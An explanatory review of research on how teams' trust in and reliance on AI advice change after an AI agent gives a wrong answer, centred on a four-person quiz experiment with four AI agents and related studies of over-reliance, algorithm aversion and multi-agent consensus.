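# How a team's trust in AI changes after it follows a wrong AI recommendation

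## What trust, reliance and calibration mean when a team uses AI advice

Teams consult AI systems much as they would an outside expert, and they sometimes accept wrong answers. After such a mistake, a team may keep using the same system, switch to another or stop consulting AI, depending partly on how its members' trust has changed. Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in machines for decades, mostly by observing one person with one machine. Teams are more complicated because several people must settle on one course of action and may have several AI systems to choose from.

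Suppose four people in a quiz must give a single answer to which planet has the shortest day. Two think it is Jupiter, one thinks Mercury and one thinks Saturn. Four AI agents are available (an AI agent here is an AI system that a team can consult or that works as a member of the team). The group asks agent A, which answers Saturn, and submits that answer. The quizmaster announces that the correct answer was Jupiter and asks the next question, with the same four agents available. Researchers have had groups of four answer 45 questions in roughly this form.

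*Consultation* is the decision to ask agent A, and *adoption* is the decision to submit its answer as the team's own. Both are forms of *reliance*, the observable use of AI advice. *Trust* is harder to observe because it is a person's or group's expectation that an agent will be right or helpful when the outcome is uncertain. An *appraisal* is a member's stated numerical estimate of how accurate an agent or a teammate is. If the four members had written down beforehand how often they expected agent A to be right, one might have put 80% and another 55%, a difference that researchers could not see from the team's adoption of the answer alone.

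*Over-reliance* means following AI advice that is wrong, as this team has just done. *Under-reliance* means rejecting, or never seeking, AI advice that would have been right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and whose patient may die as a result. *Calibration* is how closely trust or reliance matches the AI's actual accuracy.

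### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that drew on research into trust between people, within organisations and in machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve an individual's goals when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of taking that risk. Lee and See sorted these definitions using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

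The placement matters because trust is not the only thing that determines reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it. Researchers still do not fully agree on the terms. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) ties trust to the willingness to accept vulnerability, which Lee and See would have counted as an intention, but like them, it treats reliance as acting on advice.

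*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested individuals and found that people who scored higher on a scale of trust and belief intention followed AI advice more often. The correlation was moderate (r = .425), and the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. The link between trust and reliance is probably weaker in a team. A member who thinks poorly of agent A may go along with Saturn because time is short or because the other three have made up their minds, so adoption by a group is weak evidence of what any one member expects.

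A team can also withdraw one form of reliance on AI while keeping another. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed teams of up to three expert quiz players, each team with two AI agents. An agent could answer some questions without the players seeing its answer first. On other questions, the players saw the agents' suggestions and then chose a final answer together. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Muting stopped the agent from answering alone for the rest of the game, but the team still saw its suggestions whenever they deliberated.

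### What it means for trust to be calibrated

Lee and See took the word "calibration" from earlier work on automation and gave it the form that later research uses. They plotted a person's trust against the automation's capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Overtrust is above the line and can lead to *misuse*, while distrust is below it and can lead to *disuse*. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground because its crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

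Two other properties in their account matter for a team that has just seen an error. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The agents in the tournament of Gor and colleagues ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy on the question set. A player who rated all of them between 55% and 60% would have had poor resolution, even if those ratings were about right on average. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. An agent that is steadily right seven times in ten will give some wrong answers without any change in its capability, so how far a single wrong answer should lower trust depends on what it shows about the agent's general accuracy.

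Well-calibrated trust does not by itself produce good decisions. A member who correctly expects agent A to be right 70% of the time may still not know whether its answer of Saturn is right. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis separate trust from *appropriate reliance*, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice in each case and act accordingly. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee report, makes the related point that calibration makes no difference to performance when the people and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If agent A misses only the questions that the four people would miss anyway, they gain no points by knowing when to doubt it.

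### When a fall in trust is a correction and when it is a new mistake

The simplest way to score reliance is to compare the quality of the advice with what the person did with it. Raees and Papangelis found this method in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Applied to a team, it gives four outcomes.

| | The team follows the advice | The team rejects the advice or never asks |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI agent is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
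| **The AI agent is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

The Saturn answer falls in the lower left cell. A team that loses trust tends to move from the left column to the right in both rows, because it does not know which row it is in before it submits an answer. As a result, it avoids some later errors but also loses some later correct answers.

Which effect is larger depends on the agent's accuracy and on how well the team would do without it. Suppose the four people answer 50 of 100 questions correctly on their own, and agent A answers 70 correctly. If they adopt all its answers, they score 70. If they stop using it because of the Saturn episode, they no longer over-rely on it, but their score falls to 50. If the agent were right on only 40 questions, the same decision would raise their score from 40 to 50. The team could see the same wrong answer about a planet in both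 cases. *Trust erosion* means a fall in trust after an error, whether or not the fall is justified. Determining whether it is justified requires comparing the team's trust with the agent's real accuracy.

A partial fall in trust can also improve or worsen calibration. If two members see the same mistake, one whose estimate of the 70% agent's accuracy drops from 85% to 72% becomes better calibrated, while one whose estimate drops from 72% to 40% becomes worse calibrated.

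The table leaves out what people thought before they saw the advice. A team that had already agreed on Saturn would have submitted it with or without agent A. For this reason, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) objects to measures that count every agreement with an AI as reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter scheme that looks only at cases where one of the person's first answer and the advice is right and the other is wrong. Over-reliance then means abandoning a right answer for wrong advice, and the opposite error is keeping a wrong answer despite right advice.

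An individual's first answer is easy to record, but a team's can be unclear. In the quiz, two of the four people had the right answer, but the team as a whole had none. Gor and colleagues avoided this problem by having each team agree on a guess before the AI suggestions appeared. Scored this way, their teams made both kinds of error. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities that correct suggestions offered, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases. These findings are about groups, but they come from only 23 players, all experienced.

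A wrong outcome does not prove that the choice was foolish. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that "appropriate reliance" has come to carry more than one meaning, and proposes separate terms for *outcome-graded* and *strategy-graded* reliance. If agent A had the best record of any available human or AI, and the four had no way to check its claim about Saturn, then adopting its answer was a reasonable strategy with a bad outcome. A team that grades itself only by outcomes will tend to change a sound policy after such an error. But a team may also have adopted answers carelessly for several rounds without consequence, in which case the first visible error is overdue evidence of a bad habit.

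### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system over other information, even when the other information is correct. It can produce errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, as when a team adopts Saturn against the better knowledge of two members. It can also produce errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did. Raees and Papangelis describe how automation bias or complacency can lead to over-reliance, because people come to believe that the system is superior and may then follow its advice when it is wrong. But people can also over-rely on a wrong answer for good reasons, as in the case of the agent with the best record, so one instance of over-reliance is not enough to show that a team is biased.

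Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they may avoid the algorithm even when they have seen it outperform the human. That finding concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, as *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out, though many readers took it to mean that people dislike algorithms in general. The 2019 paper found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two results are compatible if people start out well disposed towards an algorithm and turn against it after an error, which is the order of events in the quiz round. Showing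 under-reliance requires knowing whether the AI agent was right, while showing aversion requires knowing how the team would have treated a person who made the same mistake. A team could therefore be harsher on agent A than on the member who first proposed Saturn, and still trust agent A more than its accuracy warrants.

### One agent, the set of agents, and the team

When the quizmaster reads out "Jupiter", it is not obvious whether the four people should trust only agent A less or the whole AI system. Lee and See call trust *functionally specific* when it reflects the capabilities of a particular part of a system rather than the system as a whole. A team with high specificity might even doubt agent A only on astronomy and still ask it about history. To detect differences in trust between agents, researchers must ask about each agent by name. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI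 Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) does this in a game with two AI agents, using a questionnaire in which players rate their trust in the "Defense AI" and the "Offense AI" separately from 1 to 5.

The four people may instead lower their trust in all the agents, reasoning that if one AI makes things up, the others probably do too. *Spillover* is a change in trust in one AI agent caused by another agent's performance. It can be justified, because if all four agents ran on the same underlying model, a mistake by one would be evidence about the rest. But the agents in Gor and colleagues' tournament had different builders and drew on several models, and a team that judged the best agent by the worst would have given up a good deal of correct advice.

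Finally, the mistake may affect trust in the team, including its human members. One of the four argued for asking agent A, perhaps another argued for accepting its answer, and the two who were right about Jupiter gave way. Each may now think differently about the others' judgment or the team's ability to recognise a bad answer. The National Academies committee expects trust in a team to depend in part on how its members perceive the AI teammate's decisions and actions. It adds that trust also spreads through reputation and gossip, so someone who has never used an agent can come to distrust it.

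Lee and See define trust in terms of an individual's goals, and their definition does not cover how four people's attitudes combine into one. Studies of one person with one machine cannot show distrust spreading between team members, so the committee called for research on larger units, including teams of three to eight.

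## An experiment with four people, four AI agents and 45 questions

*Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making* (Ye, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with the same form as the planet quiz. The researchers, at Tongji University in Shanghai and the University of California, Santa Barbara, wanted to predict whether a team would answer each question by itself or pay to ask an AI agent. They recruited 30 teams of four people and gave each team four agents to choose from. Every member also rated every agent at regular intervals, so the records could show how a wrong answer affects a team's trust, but the researchers did not publish that analysis.

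### How a team answered a question

Each team worked through 45 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on subjects such as history, science and technology. The members used an online platform for group experiments and could communicate only by text chat. They had two minutes per question, split into four timed phases.

| Phase | Time | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | Each member recorded an answer alone |
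| 2 | 30 seconds | The members saw one another's answers and discussed them |
| 3 | 15 seconds | The team decided whether to ask an agent, and which one |
| 4 | 45 seconds | The team submitted its answer |

The platform then displayed the correct answer, so a team that had adopted a wrong answer from an agent found out at once.

For each question, all four members had to choose the same answer or the same agent to ask, and they could ask only one. After an agent replied, they had to agree on an answer to submit. A team that failed to agree got the question wrong. Such failures were probably rare, because 31 teams in a similar experiment agreed on an average of 42 out of 45 questions. That experiment, reported in *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues, 2020), used the same platform and nearly the same procedure.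 Several researchers worked on both papers, but neither paper makes clear whether the two experiments shared any teams.

Each agent gave the correct answer with a fixed probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The members knew only that every agent was right at least half the time, but with enough answers they could learn how the agents differed. Ye and colleagues are inconsistent about who could use which agent. In their introduction, each member has access to "its own AI agent", but in their account of the decisions, the whole team chooses among all four. The second version fits the rule that everyone must agree on which agent to ask.

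A team earned 4 points for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. It also lost 1 point for consulting an agent, whatever the agent answered, so a team that consulted one scored either 3 or −2 on the question. If a team's own best answer has a probability *p* of being right, submitting it earns on average 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1 points. Asking an agent with accuracy *a* and adopting its answer earns on average 3*a* − 2(1 − *a*), or 5*a* − 2. Consulting therefore raises the average score only if the agent is over 20 percentage points more accurate than the team.

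Suppose a team thinks its best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Submitting that answer earns 1.5 points on average. Asking an agent that is right 90% of the time would earn 2.5, but asking one that is right 60% of the time would earn only 1. A team that could not tell these agents apart would sometimes give up points for advice that lowered its expected score, and sometimes skip advice that would have raised it.

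### What the members recorded

After every fifth question, each member filled in a survey about the other people and the agents. Askarisichani and colleagues describe a standard method for rating the people, in which each member divides 100 chips among the four team members, including themselves, according to how much each person influenced that member's own answers. Someone who had ignored the discussion would keep all 100 chips. Each member also rated the accuracy of all four agents.

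Team members rated the agents' accuracy individually, but decided as a group which agents to consult and whether to adopt their recommendations. Few experiments record both individual ratings and group decisions. Nine surveys of 30 four-person teams, with each member rating four agents, would produce 4,320 ratings if none were missing. Researchers could compare these with the record of which agents each team had consulted and whether those agents were right.

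### Accurate about people, inaccurate about agents

The Santa Barbara group later summarised its experiments in a review, *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* (Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues, 2022). The group reported that people appraised one another accurately but had difficulty appraising the AI agents. If so, many members were already misjudging an agent's accuracy when it gave them a wrong answer, and a fall in trust could have made their judgement either more or less accurate.

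The review gives no figures for this result, and "accurately" needs qualification. In the 2020 experiment, members credited more influence to teammates who answered more questions correctly on their own, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.35). The pattern was clearest in one team whose members were right on 49%, 70%, 36% and 58% of the questions. The others soon identified the 70% member as the most influential. Weaker players were less discerning and tended to spread their chips evenly.

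Rating an agent also differs from dividing chips because a member has to estimate how often the agent is right. To divide chips, a member only has to judge who has mattered more than whom, and could give the best teammate the most chips without knowing that this person was right 70% of the time.

Teams probably had difficulty with the agents largely because they had little evidence about them. Ye and colleagues report that teams consulted an agent on about 25.7% of questions, or about 12 of the 45. That is about three consultations per agent if a team divided them evenly. By contrast, every member saw each teammate's answer to every question, whether or not the team used it.

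Three answers are too few to tell a 60% agent from a 90% agent, as the probabilities of each possible record show.

| Correct answers out of three | 60% agent | 90% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 24.3% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 2.7% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.1% |

Over three consultations, an agent that is right 60% of the time has a perfect record more than one time in five, and an agent that is right 90% of the time makes at least one mistake more than one time in four. If a team consulted each of them three times, the worse agent would have an equal or better record about 34% of the time. With 45 answers from each, that would happen well under 1% of the time. A team could instead have spent all 12 consultations on one agent and come to know it fairly well, but it would have learned nothing about the other three.

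The shortage of evidence about the agents was worst at the start. In the 2020 experiment, the way members divided influence changed little after the fourth survey, which came after 20 questions. By then, a member had seen 20 answers from each teammate but, at the consultation rate that Ye and colleagues report, would have seen only one or two from the average agent.

Members could also have rated the agents quite accurately without using the evidence. Someone who knew only that the agents were right at least half the time, and rated each one at 75%, would never have been off by more than 15 points. Taking a short record at face value could easily have led to a larger error. If an agent that was 90% accurate got one of three answers wrong, a member relying on that record would have rated it 67%, which is 23 points too low. The review does not report whether the members' ratings were more accurate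 than a constant 75%, so it is hard to know how poor they were.

Askarisichani and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the members, who in their view avoided risk and did not explore the agents' abilities enough. But the members had some reason not to use points on testing. Raising the average from three consultations per agent to ten would have taken 28 more consultations and used 28 points. Always adopting the answers of a 90% agent instead of those of a 60% agent would have gained 18 points over the 12 consultations that a typical team made. However, a team that had found a 90% agent could have gained more by consulting it more often, and a consultation on a hard question could have earned back the points it used.

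In the tournament that Gor and colleagues observed, teams had more evidence about each agent because they saw both of their agents' suggestions for every bonus question they won, without having to pay. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. This result is about reliance, not appraisals, but it suggests that experienced players can keep track of an agent's record when they see enough of it.

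### The fall in trust that the papers do not measure

Ye and colleagues write that if a group has relied on a wrong answer from an agent, its "trust in that agent (and their other available AI agents) may be eroded". The sentence appears in their introduction, where they explain the procedure, and almost word for word in the 2022 review. It describes both trust erosion and spillover. Neither paper supports it by comparing members' ratings before and after an error, so it is a reasonable expectation about groups but not yet a finding.

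Ye and colleagues used the ratings in two of their four models of team decisions. They judged all four models by how well each predicted which answer a team would choose or which agent it would ask. A model can predict these choices well without anyone working out how much a particular mistake lowered a particular rating. The only result that the researchers describe in terms of trust is that teams that had asked an agent gave its answer a great deal of weight before they knew whether it was right.

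Ye and colleagues also mention in passing that the ratings of the agents converged during the experiment. If they mean that each member's ratings settled over time, mistakes near the end probably had little lasting effect on those ratings. But ratings can settle after a sharp early fall or after a series of small adjustments, and the paper does not show which happened.

### How the same records could supply the measurement

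The experiment probably produced enough AI errors to test directly how trust changes after one. Thirty teams answered 1,350 questions and consulted an agent on about 347 of them. If the agents they asked were right 75% of the time on average, about 87 of those consultations returned a wrong answer. Around 77 of these would have come after the first survey, so all four team members would have rated the agent both before and after the mistake, giving about 300 pairs of ratings.

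For each wrong answer that a team adopted from an agent, an analyst would subtract each member's earlier rating of that agent from the later one. Ratings can drift for other reasons, so the analyst could compare this change with the change after a team adopts a right answer. If members lowered their ratings by an average of 18 points after a wrong answer and raised them by 3 after a right one, the difference would be 21 points.

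This comparison would isolate the effect of an AI error unusually well. Outside the laboratory, AI systems tend to make more mistakes on some kinds of question than on others, so a fall in trust may reflect the type of question as well as the error. Here, each agent had a fixed probability of being right. If the platform drew the answers at random, chance determined which questions each agent got wrong. The analyst would only have to compare agents of equal accuracy, since a 60% agent would give more wrong answers than a more accurate one.

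Because the researchers set each agent's accuracy, they could also tell whether a fall in a member's rating moved it closer to the agent's real accuracy or further away. Averaging the falls across all agents would hide this difference. Applying the same subtraction to the agents that the team had not asked would test for spillover.

Separating adopting an agent's answer from only asking for it would also help. Some teams must have asked an agent, rejected its wrong answer and submitted a better one. They saw the same mistake as the teams that adopted it, but lost fewer points. If their ratings fell just as far, the members were responding to evidence about the agent. If the ratings fell further in teams that had adopted the answer, the lost points or the embarrassment of having agreed to it also lowered them.

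The timing of the surveys limits this analysis. Members first rated the agents after question five, so there is no earlier rating to compare if an agent made its mistake before then. Those early mistakes might have had the greatest effect, because members knew least about the agent. After a later mistake, a team could answer as many as four more questions before rating the agents again. The delay is a limited problem because a team made only about 1.3 consultations between surveys, so many of those intervals would contain a single mistake and no other answer from the same agent. A more serious limitation is that the four members of a team share the same events and discuss them. Their ratings are not independent, so the 300 pairs would carry much less information than 300 pairs from unconnected people.

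No later paper by the four authors appears to contain such an analysis. A project page at UC Santa Barbara describes plans for further research on human-AI teams, funded by the US Army Research Office. The aims include modelling how teams cope with the limited data they can gather in short sessions and how they react to interventions, but the page gives no results.

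## How a group comes to adopt a wrong AI answer

A quiz team that submitted an agent's wrong answer had first decided to consult the agent and then decided to adopt its answer. The second decision is harder to explain, because at least one of the four members may already have chosen the right answer. Ye and colleagues modelled how teams made that decision, and other researchers have since varied how much the AI knows and how many AI systems agree.

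### How much weight teams gave the agent's answer

Ye and colleagues tried to predict which of the four options a team would submit after an agent had replied. One of their models, the influence model, scores each option. Every option gets (1 − *w*) × *d*, where *d* is the total influence centrality of the members who first chose it. A member's influence centrality is that person's total weight in the group's decision, direct and through others, and the four members' centralities add up to 1. The option the agent named also gets *w* × *a*, where *a* is the members' combined rating of the agent's accuracy. The number *w* ranges from 0, where the team ignores the agent, to 1, where it ignores its own members. The researchers estimated *w* at 0.9 from 20 randomly chosen teams and tested the model on the other 10.

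Suppose the four people in the planet quiz have equal influence and together rate agent A at 75%. Saturn, which the agent and one member chose, scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. Jupiter, which two members chose, scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and Mercury scores 0.025. The model therefore predicts that the team will submit Saturn, even though twice as many members chose Jupiter.

The researchers also tested a Bayesian model, which treats every answer, human or AI, as evidence whose strength depends on how often its source has been right so far. It has no fixed weight for the agent. They then ran both models with part of the information removed. The table shows each version's loss, which measures how badly it predicted the teams' choices. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 1.39.

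| What the model uses | Bayesian model | Influence model |
|---|---|---|
| Members' answers only | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Agent's answer only | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The agent's answer predicted what a team would submit much better than the members' own answers did. Adding the members' opinions still cut the influence model's loss by more than half, but it barely improved the Bayesian model. Even a correct prediction adds to the loss unless the model was certain of it, so the losses are not error rates and don't measure how often teams adopted an agent's answer, right or wrong.

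### Why 0.9 does not measure blind trust

With a weight of 0.9 on the agent, the influence model always favours the agent's answer in practice, so the weight does not mean that teams accepted nine answers in ten. Jupiter would score only 0.1 if all four members chose it, while Saturn, the agent's answer, would score 0.45 even if they rated the agent at just 50%. For the same team, the Bayesian model would instead favour Jupiter over Saturn by nine to one if each member had been right half the time and the agent 75% of the time.

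The experiment probably contains few cases that could settle this disagreement, because a team whose members agreed had little reason to lose a point by asking for advice. Ye and colleagues suggest that the weight was high because teams consulted an agent only when they were unsure. Teams did not ask on roughly three-quarters of the questions, so they never saw an agent's answer to those. The estimate of 0.9 therefore describes how teams treat advice they have already decided they need. It would probably have been lower if the platform had shown teams an agent's answer to every question. In the trivia tournament, where experienced players saw AI suggestions without asking for them, teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion.

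Giving the agent a heavy weight can also be sensible when it is more accurate than the team. But Askarisichani and colleagues, reviewing the group's experiments, concluded that teams relied too much on an agent once they had decided to consult it, and had difficulty reconciling its wrong answer with possibly correct answers from their own members. They do not report how often teams followed wrong answers, or how often a member had the right answer when a team did so. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether teams relied on the agent too much or followed a good policy that sometimes leads to errors.

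The quiz rules may also have contributed. All four members had to agree within 45 seconds, so a divided team could end its argument by accepting the agent's answer, even if some members doubted it. The models cannot separate answers accepted to end an argument from answers accepted out of trust.

### Groups compared with individuals

Discussion could protect a group from a wrong AI answer, because one member may notice an error that the others miss. It could also spread the error if a confident member supports the AI. Few researchers have directly compared groups with individuals.

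*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of groups and individuals who used AI help to judge the risk that defendants would reoffend. The groups' decisions were fairer by the standard of accuracy equality, under which decisions should be equally accurate for different kinds of defendant. Groups were also more willing to credit the AI when they decided correctly. This could lead them to rely on it more, but crediting the AI after a correct decision is different from following a wrong recommendation.

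Whether the group or the AI answers first may matter too. Natali et al. (2026) distinguish group-first from AI-first arrangements and assess both automation bias and algorithm aversion, in what they describe as the first study of its kind on group deliberation. The quiz was group-first, since members saw one another's answers before any agent replied. If an agent had answered "Saturn" first, a member with a weak preference for Jupiter might never have mentioned it.

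### Eighty-one teams and a chatbot with missing facts

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest rates for real groups. In the study, 215 students in 81 teams had to choose the best of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The task was a *hidden profile*, in which each person knows some facts that the others do not, and the team must pool them to find the best candidate. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the facts that everyone received made the other three look better, so most people were likely to start with a wrong preference.

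Twenty-five teams of three worked without AI. Another 28 teams of three could talk to Alex, a chatbot based on ChatGPT that had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. The last 28 teams had two people, and their version of Alex had only the facts that a third person would have received, so it recommended a wrong candidate. The researchers did not tell any team how much information Alex had.

Nine of the 22 teams scored on this measure (41%) chose the wrong candidate that the partly informed chatbot recommended, while 79% of teams accepted the fully informed chatbot's correct recommendation. Overall, 68% of teams with the fully informed chatbot chose Gamma, the correct candidate, compared with 29% of teams with the partly informed chatbot and 28% with no AI.

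The teams could thus tell good advice from bad to some extent, even though nobody had told them which they were getting. Those with the partly informed chatbot questioned its answers more often, and their members reported slightly less trust in it after the discussion, an average of 3.21 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for the fully informed version. Zercher and colleagues attribute this to whether members could confirm what the chatbot told them. At least one member had seen each fact the fully informed chatbot had, but the partly informed chatbot produced facts that neither member had seen. Those facts were true, and the team needed them to identify Gamma. The teams had good reason to doubt the recommendation, but they seem to have doubted the facts as well.

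Teams that rejected the wrong recommendation often still chose a wrong candidate. Thirteen of the 22 teams rejected it, but only eight of all 28 teams with that chatbot chose Gamma, the right candidate, so at least five of those 13 chose a different wrong one. In all eight teams that chose Gamma, at least one person had preferred Gamma before the discussion.

The 41% also overstates the chatbot's effect, because some of the nine teams would have chosen the same candidate without it. In 24 of the 28 teams, the group chose someone at least one member had already preferred. Among the teams without AI, 18 of 25 chose a wrong candidate. If those 18 were split evenly among the three wrong candidates, about 24% of teams would have chosen each one. By that rough estimate, the recommendation raised the share of teams choosing that candidate by about 17 percentage points. The estimate is uncertain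 because there were few teams and team sizes differed between the two conditions.

These teams had studied the candidates for ten minutes and formed preferences before they met Alex, whereas the quiz teams usually turned to an agent because they were not sure of any answer. A group is probably more likely to adopt a wrong AI answer when it has no favourite of its own.

### When several AI systems agree on a wrong answer

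In the quiz experiment, a team could ask only one AI agent per question. Elsewhere, a team could ask several and treat their agreement as confirmation. The experiments on agreement between AIs tested individuals, so they show how it affects one person's judgement but not how a team would respond.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people online. In the main study, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AIs, each right on exactly 70% of cases. Each person made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered, read the AIs' predictions and explanations, and answered again.

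The table shows how often people abandoned a correct first answer when the AI, or most of the AIs, gave the wrong one. The figures are averages across participants.

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, wrong | 51% | 27% | 44% |
| Three AIs, all wrong | 79% | 58% | 68% |
| Three AIs, two wrong | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Five AIs, all wrong | 80% | 42% | 56% |
| Five AIs, four wrong | 49% | 50% | 38% |
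| Five AIs, three wrong | 32% | 16% | 33% |

With three AIs, a single correct dissenter greatly reduced over-reliance in all three tasks. With five AIs, people abandoned correct answers less often when the panel was split three to two than when it was unanimous, but the difference was statistically significant only in the income task. The number of AIs by itself did not significantly affect how often people abandoned correct answers.

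Some of this deference is justified, because agreement among AIs is evidence that their answer is right. If three AIs were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a unanimous prediction would be right about 93% of the time, and a two-to-one majority only 70%. But all the AIs in the experiment had learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes were likely to overlap, and their agreement was probably weaker evidence than in this calculation. A team that asks several agents built on the same model would face the same problem.

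Listening to several AIs still helped on average. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (about 68% against 64%), but there was no clear difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs did no better than three, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute partly to close splits among the AIs that left people uncertain. They also tested AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone on another 88 people, but this changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

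In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied how agreement among AI agents affects people's opinions and confidence over time. Each of 127 participants joined a group chat with three agents running on the language model GPT-4o. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant's opinion throughout. In another, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In a third, one agent opposed it at first, and the two supporters then changed sides one after the other. Participants reported their opinion and confidence before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

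On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. United opposition also raised their confidence sooner. When the agents changed sides gradually, confidence rose later but ended well above its level with one opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that people can experience growing agreement as accumulating evidence, even when the information has not changed. A team that watches one agent after another switch to Saturn might likewise become more confident in that answer. However, the agents' positions were based on the participant's opinion, not on the correct answer, so the experiment measured persuasion rather than over-reliance.

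Agreement among the agents did not persuade everyone. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordinated pressure and became more convinced of their original opinion. Others dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. Participants' reactions depended partly on whether they thought the agents had reached their views independently.

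In a human team, a member can also dissent. The two people who chose Jupiter could have challenged the agent's answer, but neither experiment tested whether a human objection protects people from a wrong AI consensus as well as an AI objection does. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues start from the finding that groups do not always use AI assistance appropriately. They examine what happens when a language model joins a group's discussion as a devil's advocate.

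## How trust is measured across a sequence of tasks

To find out how an AI's error affects a team's trust, researchers need to measure that trust before and after the error. They can ask members how much they trust the AI, or observe how the team uses its later answers. Most of these measures come from studies of individuals, and the behavioural ones especially need adjusting for teams.

### Asking members for ratings

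Many researchers use a questionnaire with several questions about the same system. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, used Muir's trust questionnaire, which has nine questions answered on sliders from 0 to 100. Twelve engineering students each searched a simulated town for threats in three missions of 40 sites. At each site, an AI agent recommended whether to use an armoured robot for protection. The students filled in the questionnaire after each mission.

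Averaging several ratings reduces the effect of one careless answer, but it can also hide which ratings changed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to rate an AI on four statements, including one about its reliability and one about whether it had their best interests in mind. A team that has just lost points by following a wrong recommendation about Saturn has reason to lower the first rating but not the second, so its average would fall less than its expectation of the AI's accuracy. A score of 4.4 on a seven-point scale also can't be compared directly with an agent's 70% accuracy. Questionnaires like these can detect a loss of trust, but they can't establish whether trust now matches the AI's accuracy more closely or less.

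A widely used scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 has 12 statements, five of them about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive." Researchers often reverse the distrust scores and add them to the rest. The National Academies committee suggests measuring distrust separately, because there is some evidence that it is related to trust but not its exact opposite. After an error, a team member might stop expecting agent A to be right without coming to see it as deceptive.

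Bhat and colleagues also asked for a single trust rating after every site. This gave them 120 ratings per person, compared with three questionnaires, so they could match a fall in trust to the recommendation just before it. However, a single rating is noisier than an average of nine. The rating screen also showed information about the latest interaction, which may have made the ratings follow the latest result more closely.

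Frequent ratings are harder to collect from a team with several agents. Rating all four agents after each of the 45 questions would have required 180 ratings from each member of a quiz team. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 36 by asking for ratings only after every fifth question. They also asked for estimates of accuracy, which an analyst can compare directly with an agent's real accuracy. But these estimates leave out other reasons for avoiding an agent, such as embarrassment over its last mistake.

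### Watching what the team does

Researchers can observe behaviour without interrupting the team. The simplest behavioural measure is the consultation rate, the share of questions on which the team asks an agent. If the rate drops after an error, trust may have fallen, but the questions may also have become easier. The rate also doesn't measure what the team does with the answers. The quiz teams seldom consulted an agent, which suggests low trust, but the great weight they gave its answers suggests high trust.

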